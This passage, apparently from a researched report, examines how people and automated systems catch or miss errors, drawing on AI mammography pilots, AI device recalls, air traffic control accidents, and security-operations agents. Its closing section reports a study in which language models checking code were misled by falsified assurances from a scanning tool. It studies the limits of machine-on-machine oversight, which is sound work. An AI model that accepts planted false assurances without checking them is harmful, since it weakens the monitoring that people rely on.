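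| First reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 10% |
| First reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

At the original threshold, the software would have recommended recall for about 440 of the first 3,678 women, compared with about 175 for the first readers. In a working service, arbitrators would have had to review most of the extra cases.

Yet the software was as good as before at telling mammograms with cancer from those without. Its AUC was 0.98 both in the pilot and on the older images, counting only cancers found at screening. Scores had risen while the threshold stayed the same, so too many mammograms scored above it.

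Newer machines probably caused part of the shift. In the earlier test, the software recommended recall for 6.3% of women imaged on an older Hologic model and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer one, so knowing the manufacturer was not enough to choose a threshold. Human readers were also recalling fewer healthy women than in 2016, especially at the second service, which widened the gap without any change in the software.

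The researchers noticed the problem when they reviewed the recall rates after about two weeks. They wanted the software's rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. The new threshold achieved this at the first service, but at the second the gap was still more than five points. The two services needed different settings even though they are in the same city and used the same software.

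Recall rates also varied considerably from week to week, which makes gradual drift hard to see. If a service screened 400 women a week and its software recommended recall for 6.7% of them on average, chance alone would move the weekly figure between about 4% and 9%. Missed cancers are even harder to track, because the whole pilot included only 73 cancers found at screening.

The researchers monitored recall rates because they did not yet know which women had cancer. This works well for detecting a threshold that is too low, since staff will soon notice too many flags. A threshold that is too high would produce fewer flags and less work, and might look like an improvement. The cancers it missed would be discovered over the next three years.

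### Local machines, updates and average accuracy

There are many chances for this sort of mismatch in British hospitals. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected the settings of 498 mammography systems. These covered seven models, each with two to seven versions of its workstation software and several ways of processing images. Siemens systems used between 80% and 150% of the standard X-ray dose. One centre had settings that the auditors found nowhere else.

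The auditors did not run AI on the images, so they identified where errors could arise but did not show that any had. But they describe an earlier case in which an upgrade to image-processing software made a barely visible change to the sharpness of mammograms. AI then recommended recall about four times as often, until researchers adjusted its threshold. An engineer who installs such an upgrade may not know that another company's software depends on the old images.

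Updates to the AI have mixed effects. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of the software Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 689 of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 642 for the older one. But among 200 interval cancers, 23 gained the top score under the newer version and 24 lost it.

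The new version is better overall, and a lower score is not always a new mistake, since some of these cancers may not have been visible at screening. But 11 of the cancers found at screening also dropped below the top score, and three of those had looked suspicious to both radiologists. Radiologists who have learned what the old version tends to miss will have to learn what the new one tends to miss.

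Because of these local differences, an average from published studies is a poor guide to how AI will perform in a particular hospital. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled 14 studies with 1.2 million examinations and found an average AUC of 0.89. The 95% prediction interval, the range where a new study's result would probably fall, ran from 0.73 to 0.96. At the bottom of that range, the software would be clearly worse than a typical radiologist.

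AUC does not depend on the threshold, so even this range leaves out errors caused by the choice of threshold. The NHS software had an AUC of 0.98 but recommended two to three times as many recalls as the first readers. Nine studies in the review reported sensitivity and specificity at a chosen threshold, but researchers had chosen it in different ways. In two of the nine, they picked the threshold that worked best on the test images, which makes the software look better than it is.

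The review also found no measurable improvement in accuracy between 2019 and 2025, but the technology may still have improved, because the studies tested different systems on different women. Larsen and colleagues compared two versions on the same mammograms and found that the AUC rose from 0.908 to 0.928.

### Whether people and AI miss the same cancers

As the calculation with correlated misses showed, a person can correct an AI's error only if they don't make the same error. At Johns Hopkins, radiologists missed 18 cancers that were discovered within a year. The software had marked three of those in the right place, and 172 of the 187 cancers that the radiologists found. The radiologists and the software missed the same 15 of these 205 cancers, when two or three would be expected if their misses were unrelated.

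That probably exaggerates how far radiologists and software naturally agree, because the radiologists saw the software's marks while they read and may have relied on them. Some of the 18 may also have been invisible on a mammogram. MRI scans of high-risk women revealed nine, and a chest scan for another purpose revealed one. The software gave the three it marked only intermediate scores, as it did for about a third of women without cancer, so the radiologists had little reason to act on those marks.

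Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, studied 46 interval cancers from Norway that two radiologists had missed without AI. Three radiologists who knew where each cancer had later appeared looked at the screening images again:

| What the reviewers saw at the cancer site | Cancers | Marked correctly by AI |
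|---|---|---|
| Obvious signs | 8 | 5 |
| Subtle or non-specific signs | 19 | 10 |
| Nothing that warranted recall | 19 | 1 |

The software therefore found most of the clear human errors and almost none of the cancers that the reviewers could not see. The numbers are small, and reviewers can more easily call a sign obvious when they know where to look. Still, if 41% of interval cancers left no usable sign on these images, neither more careful reading nor better checking of the AI would have caught them, and it would be unfair to count them as errors by the radiologist or the software.

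The earlier test at five NHS services gives a larger estimate of how much human and AI misses differ. When software replaced the second reader, the new pair flagged 231 women with cancer whom two people had missed, and missed 40 whom two people had flagged. Some of the 231 were flagged by luck, since the software had located the tumour in only 58% of the interval cancers it flagged. The comparison also excludes arbitration, which removed most of the software's lead in the London study. People and AI evidently miss many of the same cancers, but enough different ones for a second check to be useful.

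### Recalls of faulty devices

When developers miss a fault in a device, the manufacturer may have to recall it, which means withdrawing or correcting units already sold. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked up 950 AI devices in US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records. Sixty of the devices accounted for 182 recalls, 109 of which manufacturers attributed to diagnostic or measurement errors. Of the 182 recalls, 79 began within a year of the device's clearance for sale, so early testing had missed faults that soon became apparent. Devices with no reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

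Two other studies seem to disagree about whether design or use causes more recalls of AI medical devices. In the 162 recalls covered by *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025), the recorded root cause was software design in 68 cases and use error in two. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, 43 of which manufacturers had recalled, and concluded that problems with use most often triggered recalls.

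Ren and colleagues' data do not support that conclusion. The data show whether anyone had ever reported a given type of problem with a device, but not whether that problem led to the recall. Of the 43 recalled devices, 12 had reports of usage problems, 11 of software problems and 10 of wrong output, while 22 had no reports of any kind.

Chen and colleagues' figures are better evidence about causes, but they cannot show what share of all errors begins with designers. Manufacturers recall products that are faulty, so a doctor who ignores a correct flag will not cause a recall. Many of the faults may also be unrelated to AI, since the FDA's list includes scanners and other machines with AI inside. In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of software-only devices. A badly chosen local threshold, like the one in London,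 might never appear in recall records, because staff can adjust it without a recall.

### How far one correction can reach

Defenders of automation reply that people can measure such faults and correct them for everyone at once. Software is indeed easier to measure. Larsen and colleagues could run two versions on the same 117,709 mammograms, which no radiologist would have time to read twice. Cooke and colleagues found a shortcut, retrained a model and checked that the shortcut was mostly gone. If a vendor did the same, every hospital that installed the update would benefit.

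The argument is weaker for settings. The London researchers could not correct the threshold once for the whole country, or even for both services. Someone has to check it at each site, and again whenever the hospital changes its machines or image processing, or the vendor updates the AI. Britain has hundreds of differently configured systems, so these checks have to continue permanently.

Corrections can also be slow. When Lee and colleagues ended their study, 108 of the 182 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years. Some faulty devices may still have been in use, although a recall may stay open only because paperwork is unfinished.

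These audits do not show that AI makes more errors than the people it assists. In the earlier NHS test, the software flagged 54.1% of the women who had cancer or would develop it within 39 months, while the first readers flagged 43.7%. The pilot shows that a good model can perform badly at a new site until someone adjusts it. At the London services, a research team had planned to review the recall rates after two weeks. A hospital that just buys the software may not have such a team or a planned review.

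## Accident investigations and simulations in air traffic control

In air traffic control, people have sometimes discovered badly chosen settings and other latent errors only after a crash or a national shutdown. The warning systems and flight-planning software in these cases follow rules that engineers wrote, rather than learning from examples, so the official investigations are only indirect evidence about AI.

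### Warnings that have prevented accidents

Large airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS. It sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with each aircraft's identity and altitude, and calculates how soon each could meet the airliner. If one is getting close, the pilots hear a traffic advisory, "Traffic, traffic". If the danger grows, they get a resolution advisory, an order to climb or descend.

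Mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 killed 226 people. Congress then required large airliners to carry TCAS, and airlines had installed it by the end of 1993. From then until January 2025, no passenger jet had a fatal mid-air collision in the United States. At one every eight years, there would have been about four, but two accidents are too few to establish a rate. Radar and airspace rules also improved over the same period, so the improvement in safety cannot all be attributed to TCAS.

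Terrain warnings have a similar record. Wiener and Curry described how crashes into the ground fell sharply after 1974. But early systems measured only the height above the ground directly below, so they gave little notice of a steep mountain ahead. In 1995 an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, about 12 seconds after its warning sounded, and 159 people died. Newer systems compare the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain, so they can warn much earlier. The best argument for automation is that engineers can find a design limit and remove it from whole fleets, as they did here.

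Collision-avoidance systems such as TCAS protect people only if crews follow them. In 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, a TCAS alert instructed the crew of a Russian airliner to climb while a controller told them to descend. The crew obeyed the controller, and their plane hit a cargo jet, killing 71 people. Aviation authorities have since clarified that pilots should follow TCAS if the two conflict.

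### LaGuardia, March 2026

Late on 22 March 2026, a regional jet landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport hit a fire truck crossing the runway, killing both pilots. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American aviation accidents, has not yet determined the cause, but its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) reconstructs the events almost second by second.

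A controller cleared the jet to land at 23:35:07. Seven emergency vehicles on their way to another aircraft needed to cross the same runway. Their first radio call was unreadable because somebody else transmitted at the same time. At 23:37:04 the controller cleared the lead truck and the vehicles behind it to cross. The jet was then 130 feet above the ground and about 4,400 feet from the crossing point, and it hit the truck 20 seconds later.

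LaGuardia has a surface warning system called ASDE-X, which combines radar with transponder signals to show controllers where aircraft and vehicles are. It is also designed to sound an alarm when two of them are about to collide. None of the seven vehicles had a transponder, so the system had to follow them by radar alone. They were so close together that their radar returns kept merging and separating. The display showed two targets instead of seven, and the system never had a reliable track of the truck to compare with the jet's, so no alarm sounded.

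A different warning from the same system did work. Red lights in the taxiway come on automatically when an aircraft is about to use the runway. The system needs to track only the aircraft to do this. The lights came on 13 seconds before the controller cleared the truck and stayed on until the truck was about to enter the runway. They are designed to go out two or three seconds before an aircraft reaches the crossing.

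The firefighters therefore faced much the same conflict as the Russian crew over Überlingen. The controller had given them permission to go, but the automatic red lights meant stop. In WTOP's *Key takeaways from a report into the deadly plane crash at LaGuardia* (2026), the former airline pilot John Cox argues that the truck should never have passed the lights, whatever the controller said. Jeff Guzzetti, a former crash investigator, thinks the lights may have been hard to see in the dark on wet pavement.

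It is uncertain whether an alarm in the tower would have prevented the crash, and the NTSB's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, said the question needed more work, according to the Associated Press' *Seconds before LaGuardia crash, controller cleared the fire truck to cross* (2026). The timeline suggests that an alarm would have gained only a few seconds. The truck started moving at 23:37:07. AIN's *ASDE-X Runway Safety System Failed To Alert in LaGuardia CRJ Collision* (2026) puts the controller's first order to stop nine seconds before the cockpit recording ended, which was about eight seconds after the truck set off. Even a perfect alarm could hardly have sounded before the truck moved, and a truck moving slowly more than 400 feet from a runway may not look like a conflict yet.

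The controller ordered the truck to stop while it was still more than 200 feet from the runway and had time to do so. But the firefighter operating the truck's water turret told investigators that he heard "stop stop stop" without knowing whom it was for. He realized it was for them only when he heard the truck's name, and then noticed that they were already on the runway. The alarm might have given the controller the few extra seconds needed to repeat the order in time, but a clearer first order might have helped just as much.

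The controller made the most obvious error, apparently a slip, when he cleared a truck to drive in front of the jet two minutes after clearing the jet to land. He was doing more than his usual job, giving instructions on both the runway and ground frequencies while the only other controller on duty dealt with the emergency. WTOP reports that flight delays had raised traffic after 10 p.m. to more than double what was scheduled. Two controllers is normal for a night shift there, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, has required at least two since 2018.

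The missing transponders were a management decision. In May 2025 the FAA had urged the 35 airports with this kind of surface system to put transponders on their vehicles, and said federal money was available. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which operates LaGuardia, had not installed them. When the preliminary report came out in April 2026, the Port Authority's director said it had still made no equipment changes, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Communication failures played role in deadly crash at LaGuardia, NTSB says*. The following week, the Port Authority decided to install transponders at its three major airports, according to Shipkowski (2026), *Trackers will be added to emergency vehicles at LaGuardia*.

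The missing transponders meet Reason's test for a latent failure because the FAA had identified the weakness ten months before the accident. The Port Authority had bought other technology, and the truck carried a tablet that showed nearby aircraft but could not warn of a collision.

In August 2026, KSL's *2 air traffic controllers left work early the night of crash* cited an unnamed source as saying that two other controllers had left early that night and that the FAA was considering disciplinary action. Their absence would help explain the workload if they were supposed to be in the tower at 23:37. That isn't yet clear, because the preliminary report describes the staffing as consistent with the normal night schedule. The final report is unlikely before early 2027.

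### Washington, January 2025

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided about half a mile from Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. An alarm had sounded before the collision. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy's testimony to Congress, presents the NTSB's analysis.

One controller was directing both airplanes and helicopters, though the tower could have assigned them to separate people. He later said he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the accident, when he was directing about ten aircraft. About 90 seconds before the collision, he was directing 12. He and the pilots exchanged 29 radio transmissions in the last two minutes.

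Early in those two minutes, he told the helicopter crew about the jet. They replied that they could see it and asked for visual separation, which meant keeping clear of it by eye, and he agreed. But it was dark, and the jet was one of five airplanes approaching from the south. The crew had also missed the word "circling" in his message because of poor radio reception, so they may not have realised that the jet was turning towards a different runway.

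A conflict alert sounded in the tower about 20 seconds before the collision and would also have appeared on the controller's radar display. Less than two seconds after the alert became audible on his transmissions, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight. He then told them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter pressed a transmit key for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "pass behind that". The crew again said they could see the jet and asked for visual separation, which he approved. He was talking to another airplane when the two aircraft collided.

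The controller recalled noticing the conflict during his own scan, and his assistant heard the alert too. The controller responded with a question and a routine instruction instead of a safety alert, the urgent warning that controllers give when aircraft are dangerously close. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the lack of timely safety alerts to his high workload.

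The conflict alert also gave the controller too little information. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wilson, 2026), the NTSB's presentation on the controllers' performance, explains that such alerts were common at this airport and were presented the same way however serious the conflict was. Investigators worried that controllers had become desensitised to them.

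This problem differs a little from false flags in mammography, because many of the earlier alerts may have correctly identified aircraft that were close together. The FAA had drawn a helicopter route directly beneath the path that airliners used for landing, so alerts would sound often there. Making the sound more urgent for serious conflicts would help, but moving the route would remove many of the conflicts.

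The controller trusted the helicopter crew, not a machine. Wilson notes that visual separation had repeatedly worked, which made it harder to notice when it was failing, especially under a high workload. Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency about automation in almost the same way. Busy people may do too little to check any arrangement that nearly always works, whether it depends on people or machines.

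The jet's own collision avoidance system, TCAS, worked as designed. Near the ground, it gives traffic advisories but no orders to climb or descend, partly because an order to descend could itself cause a crash. The aircraft collided at 278 feet. The NTSB calculated that a newer system, which receives the positions other aircraft broadcast, could have given the jet's crew their first alert 59 seconds before the collision, about three times as much notice as the alert in the tower gave.

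Management decisions had created most of the danger. The FAA had data showing repeated close encounters between helicopters and airplanes near the airport, but did not analyse the data adequately or act in time. As at LaGuardia, people had identified the weakness beforehand, but the FAA did not act on recommendations from local controllers. The Army did not monitor flight data from its helicopters, so its safety staff did not know that crews routinely flew above the route's altitude limit.

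Homendy reports that enough people were in the tower to separate the two jobs, but the supervisor kept them combined, so a staff shortage doesn't explain the controller's workload. The supervisor had been working for more than four hours, over two of them in the supervisor's position, and was probably less alert as a result. The tower had no guidance to help him judge when the risk was too high, and no rule required supervisors to take breaks.

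### A warning switched off at Guam

Managers can also reduce nuisance alarms by switching them off. On 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 hit a hill about three miles short of the runway at Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The FAA had a system at the airport to warn controllers when an aircraft descended too low. To stop false alarms, the agency had disabled the warnings almost everywhere within 55 miles of the airport, leaving them active only in a ring about a mile wide at the edge of that area.

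The NTSB mainly blamed the captain for preparing and flying the approach badly, and his colleagues for failing to check him. But it also listed the disabled warning as a contributing factor and calculated that the full system would have alerted controllers about a minute before the crash.

The Guam accident shows what can happen when a setting wrongly suppresses alarms, an error that monitoring in the NHS pilot would have been slow to reveal. The change removed annoying alarms, so controllers had little reason to complain about it. To find the error, someone had to ask why the system never sounded and whether it still could.

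### One flight plan stops a national system

At 08:32 on 28 August 2023, a public holiday, a valid flight plan for a Los Angeles to Paris flight stopped British air traffic control's flight-planning software. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which the Civil Aviation Authority commissioned, explains how. The software had to find the part of the route that crossed British airspace and pass it to controllers.

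A route is a list of named points, or waypoints. A European system had added extra waypoints to the flight's plan before sending it to Britain. The British software found where the flight would enter British airspace and then looked for the exit. It rejected two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan. The next was Deauville in northern France, whose code is DVL. The original plan did include a DVL, but it was Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

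The software now calculated that the flight would leave British airspace long before entering it. It treated this as a critical error and disconnected itself, as its designers had intended, to keep corrupt data from reaching controllers. An identical backup took over, received the same plan and made the same mistake, and both systems had disconnected within about 20 seconds. This is the extreme case of the earlier calculation with two checkers, in which the second catches nothing that the first misses.

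Staff had to enter flight plans by hand, which cut the rate from around 800 an hour to 60. The automatic system was out of action for six hours, but the disruption lasted for days, affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million. Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result. The designers' error caused delays rather than danger because they had decided that the software should stop when it could not interpret a flight plan.

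NATS, which operates the system, did its own investigation and found a latent error in the software. The software's requirements had included logic that would have handled such a plan, but the manufacturer accidentally left it out of the code. Tests did not reveal the omission because none included the right combination of circumstances. NATS counts six attributes that the plan needed to trigger the error, and argues that this combination was extremely difficult to predict. The system had processed more than 15 million plans since 2018 without causing delays.

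NATS made no recommendation on this point beyond continuing to apply its existing design methods properly. That seems too lenient. Perhaps nobody could have predicted this particular plan, but engineers knew that waypoints share codes, as more than 3,000 do worldwide. They could also have run a simpler test of what happens when the software cannot process a plan for any reason. If the software had set that plan aside and continued, only one flight would have needed attention. Instead, it stopped handling all flights, and its log did not identify the plan responsible. NATS does accept that engineers should have contacted the manufacturer sooner.

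One failure in 15 million plans is still an excellent record, and no team typing plans by hand could have handled the traffic. Averaged over all those plans, the failure affected about one person for every 21 flights, mostly through delays and cancellations. But it affected them all at once, whereas a typist who confuses two waypoints usually causes a problem for one flight.

NATS immediately added filters to block similar flight plans, and it corrected the fault in the software itself within 21 days. The correction should last, which supports the claim that design errors, once found, are easier to eliminate than slips.

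Backup equipment played a part in a more recent American failure, when the FAA stopped takeoffs nationwide on 13 November 2026. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that a contractor's technician in Arkansas had forced through the installation of a new router without knowing that the main fibre line was faulty. This flooded a backup copper line with signals, which spread across the network, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026).

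In FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, the contractor, L3Harris, instead blames an incompatibility between two types of router that years of testing had not revealed. Both accounts may be accurate, because a technician's action can trigger a failure that a design fault makes possible. An investigator who had to name a single cause could choose either. The FAA has since disabled a suspect function on about 60 routers, and L3Harris has asked the manufacturer to change the software.

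### What accident reports leave out

Accident reports give a distorted picture of how well warnings work, because investigators mostly study failures. Suppose 100 pairs of aircraft are on course to collide. If an alarm saves 95 of them, investigators will write five reports, and if it saves only 50, they will write 50. The alarm will have failed in every reported case either way, so a reader who saw five reports from each set could not tell the good alarm from the poor one.

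The same problem affects judgments about people. Investigators study the controller who cleared a truck onto an occupied runway, but not the many who started to make the same mistake and corrected themselves. They also cannot tell from one accident how dangerous a condition is. For example, towers give one controller several jobs when traffic is light, and usually nothing goes wrong. To measure the added risk, someone would have to count the hours controllers spend in combined jobs and compare the rate of dangerous events with the rate when the jobs are separate.

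Reports of near misses can fill part of the gap, but near misses are harder to interpret than crashes. On 4 August 2026, the presidential helicopter, Marine One, took off near the White House as an airliner was leaving Reagan National. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), the helicopter's crew tried to warn the tower before take-off so that controllers would hold other departures, but the tower never received a readable message. FAA technicians later found that the radio site had no clear line of sight to the temporary take-off point.

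TCAS gave the airliner's pilots a traffic advisory about the president's helicopter, which they never saw, but did not instruct them to climb or descend. By the FAA's first estimate, the aircraft passed 0.82 nautical miles apart horizontally and 700 feet apart vertically. The rule requires 1.5 miles or 500 feet, so the vertical separation was enough. The advisory worked, but there is no sign that it prevented a collision. Most advisories probably attract far less attention than one involving this helicopter.

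The incident also revealed a latent fault in radio communications before it hurt anyone. Five days earlier, the helicopter squadron had told the tower that communications "had been spotty". After the incident, the FAA moved the radios to the top of the control tower. But helicopters and airplanes were still using separate frequencies, so neither crew could hear the other, as in the 2025 collision. The NTSB had criticised that arrangement in January.

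### Lessons for systems that learn

Some of these faults would be much the same in a learned system. At LaGuardia, the warning depended on input that the vehicles did not provide, just as the Swiss mammography software depended on images like those in its training data. In both cases, somebody had installed a working system where it didn't get the input it needed. Identical copies of a system also share its faults, whether or not the system is a learned one.

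The British failure is less applicable to learned systems. NATS could trace it to one piece of missing logic and write a filter for it, whereas developers usually have to retrain a learned system. A learned system might also have accepted the confusing plan and produced a plausible but wrong route. That would have avoided a national shutdown, but it could have given controllers false information about a real aircraft. Designers can add a separate rule to either kind of system to reject impossible routes, but it won't catch wrong routes that look plausible.

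The findings about human response apply best to AI systems. A controller handling 12 aircraft had about 20 seconds to respond to an alert that sounded much like many earlier ones. It would have made little difference to him whether a rule or a neural network had produced it. Better predictions might have given him more time or fewer alerts, but he would still have had to decide what each alert meant while talking to other pilots.

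### AI that shares the controller's work

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has built an AI system called DIRC that carries out some of an air traffic controller's tasks by itself and agrees with the human controller on who does what. In simulations, a controller and DIRC working together handled up to 25% more traffic than the current maximum for a section of airspace, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*.

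That figure measures capacity, not whether the pairs made fewer errors or how well controllers noticed when DIRC was wrong. Those questions matter more if airlines use the extra capacity. Suppose a section of airspace has a limit of 20 aircraft and DIRC raises it to 25. If DIRC then stops working, the controller has five more aircraft than he would be allowed to handle alone, and may not know DIRC's plan for them. Bainbridge's argument about sudden takeovers applies almost exactly. If managers kept the limit at 20, the controller would have spare time, and DIRC would be more clearly a safety measure.

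The same project tested an assistant that suggests alternative routes and airports to pilots. Pilots wanted to know why it made a recommendation and what its limitations were, which is close to Norman's demand for feedback. Such explanations would also help controllers if they had time to read them.

The FAA has started more cautiously with a tool called SMART, which it began using on a limited basis on 21 September 2026 at the three main airports around Washington, including Reagan National. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that the company Air Space Intelligence built it under a 12-year contract worth nearly $876 million. SMART uses about 200 streams of data, such as weather, flight paths and staffing, to predict congestion hours or weeks ahead and suggest changes to routes and schedules. FAA staff are supposed to review every suggestion before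 acting on it.

SMART is decision support for traffic managers, who plan the flow of flights, not for the controllers who keep aircraft apart. Don Beyer, a congressman whose district includes Reagan National, nevertheless accused the FAA of using his constituents as "guinea pigs" for an unproven system. The company's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, replied that "the machine never makes a decision", in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix* (2026). Buckendorf is right that a bad suggestion from SMART would not directly put two aircraft on a collision course, but the manager's approval may still be a weak check. A manager cannot easily recalculate the best routes from 200 streams of data, and the mammography experiments showed that even experienced people often follow wrong advice.

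If SMART's predictions are poor, managers should at least learn it within hours or days from delays and crowded airspace, whereas radiologists may not learn of a missed cancer for years. Subtle errors would be more worrying, such as a plan that regularly sends slightly too many aircraft to one controller. The controller would then make the final mistake, and investigators would have to examine the traffic plan to find out why the controller was overloaded.

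SMART could also reduce that kind of overload, even though its main purpose is to cut delays. Late flights had pushed traffic at LaGuardia to more than double the scheduled level on the night of the crash. If better planning prevents such surges, it may prevent some slips without giving controllers any new alarm to check. The tool is too new for anyone to have measured this effect.

The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, said that it had not been involved in designing, testing or introducing SMART, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). Airlines for America, which represents the major airlines, supports the tool and expects it to improve safety and efficiency. Dave Riley, a retired controller, calls it a step in the right direction but doubts that it will solve what he considers the larger problem,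 the shortage of controllers.

The size of that shortage depends on the target. In May 2026, the FAA (2026) lowered its target to 12,563 fully certified controllers. It had about 11,000 in April, which leaves a gap of roughly 1,560, or 12% of the target. Another 4,000 were in training, about 1,000 of whom had already been certified elsewhere. The FAA attributes the new target to traffic forecasts and a review of its staffing methods, and it expects better scheduling software to reduce overtime.

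Lowering the staffing target adds no controllers to towers, but it may be reasonable if the old method overstated the need. It becomes risky if managers count on efficiency gains that new tools have not yet delivered. If the tools then fall short, or fail on a busy evening, fewer people will be available to take over. The national total is also a poor guide to staffing on any one shift. The Washington tower had enough controllers on the night of the collision, but one of them was still doing two jobs.

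## Incidents and experiments in computer security and baggage screening

Companies monitor their computer networks from a security operations centre, where AI has taken over far more routine work than it has in air traffic control. Computers, email servers and network equipment keep logs of events such as sign-ins, file changes and connections. Software collects the logs and checks them against a learned model of normal activity or against detection rules, such as one that flags a hundred wrong passwords followed by a right one. It raises an alert when activity departs from the model or matches a rule. A junior analyst closes the alerts that look harmless and passes the rest to a senior colleague, who investigates and may lock an account or disconnect a computer.

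Machine-learning models have helped produce security alerts for years. Newer systems called agents, built on language models, also do much of the analyst's job. They gather the logs related to an alert, judge whether it is an attack, and either pass it on or close it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows* reports a poll of 534 security and IT leaders by the vendor Strike48. In the poll, 74% had agents in their operations centres, up from 36% in May. Only 30% gave the agents high or full autonomy, while 47% still had people approve or carry out the actions.

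Without an AI agent, security alerts often go uninvestigated. *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (Davison, 2026) reports a survey in which organisations never investigated 28% of their alerts on average. Prophet Security, which ran the survey, sells AI that investigates alerts, so it benefits from a high figure. But when an agent handles alerts that no one would have read, even a mediocre one can add detections without losing any, unless managers respond by employing fewer analysts.

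### A trial with phishing emails

Few good studies compare analysts with and without AI on cases where the researchers know the correct answers. The best recent one is Microsoft's trial of its own agent, which sorts emails that employees have reported as suspicious. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, randomly divided 167 professional analysts into three groups and gave each analyst 25 emails, five of them malicious. One group worked without the agent. Another saw its verdicts and reasons, with the emails it classified as malicious at the front of the queue. The third received the emails in the same order but did not know that AI was involved.

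The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono falsified two of its verdicts in each queue to make it appear to clear one malicious email and flag one harmless one. The table shows the share of emails that analysts misjudged.

| Email | Number per analyst | Wrong without the agent | Wrong with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, flagged by the agent | 4 | 18% | 12% |
| Malicious, cleared by the agent | 1 | 17% | 46% |
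| Harmless, cleared by the agent | 19 | 35% | 14% |
| Harmless, flagged by the agent | 1 | 48% | 54% |

These rates imply that an average analyst made about eight errors without the agent and four with it. The whole improvement came from fewer false alarms. Analysts missed about 0.9 of the five malicious emails with or without the agent, but with it, half of those misses came from the one email it had wrongly cleared. Its false flags, by contrast, did little harm, as in the Nottingham mammography experiment.

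Microsoft's product normally hides the emails it clears. Bono defends this by arguing that analysts would mostly agree with the agent anyway, but the trial's figures weaken that argument. Suppose the agent flags 80% of malicious emails, which is close to Microsoft's internal measurements, and analysts confirm 88% of those. Together they catch 70% of all malicious emails. If analysts also read the cleared emails, the total would rise to 81%, because analysts in the trial noticed just over half of the agent's mistakes.

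The better argument for hiding unflagged emails is that it saves time. With an agent of that accuracy, analysts who read only the flagged emails found about five times as many malicious ones per minute as analysts without it. Bono's headline figure of 6.5 times assumes a perfect agent, but the original set had only 11 malicious emails, and an agent that misses one in five would still catch all 11 about 9% of the time.

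Vendors' results from customers are harder to interpret. In trials lasting 124 days, Stellar Cyber's agent closed 8,047 alerts as false alarms and passed on 1,875 as real threats, according to Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* (2026). The company says the agent saved each analyst 19 minutes an hour and that people agreed with it 99.7% of the time. But Microsoft's analysts agreed with their agent more often when they could see its verdict, including when it was wrong. To learn how many of the 8,047 alerts were attacks, somebody would have to have analysts review a random sample without seeing the verdicts, or plant some simulated attacks.

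*SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an agent on cases with known answers. The agent recognised 461 of 475 real incidents and dismissed 234 of 319 false alarms. The paper reports that experienced analysts typically detect 85–90% of real attacks, but this figure comes from general operating data, not these cases. The agent did worst on attacks involving malicious files, probably because the logs recorded little about them. A manager who decides what to log can therefore cause misses that neither the agent nor an analyst could avoid.

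Other studies rely on simulation. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) reports that AI triage in a mock operations centre cut false positives from 70% to 35% and investigation time from three hours to one, but neither figure measures missed attacks. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) calculates that having analysts review every alert, instead of 12% of them, would lower the false-alarm rate from 12.6% to 0.7% but also lower detection from 97.1% to 88.5%. Detection falls because the calculation assumes that analysts wrongly dismiss one real attack in ten, so the result is not evidence about real analysts.

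### One machine checking another

If people check an agent too little, a company might have a second machine check it. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how language models treat another program's findings. They used 916 pairs of functions (short pieces of code), each containing a function with a security flaw and the same function after programmers had repaired it. The models had to determine whether a function was safe, using its code and notes from a scanning tool. The researchers had falsified some of the notes, either listing a missing safety check as present (a false assurance) or an existing check as missing (a false alarm). The models could test both kinds of note against the code.

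False assurances misled many of the models. One DeepSeek model found 75% of the flawed functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances. In a replication on seven other models, four lost between 13 and 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy on the repaired functions. They raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 67% to 79%, apparently because they led it to search for the check, which it then found.

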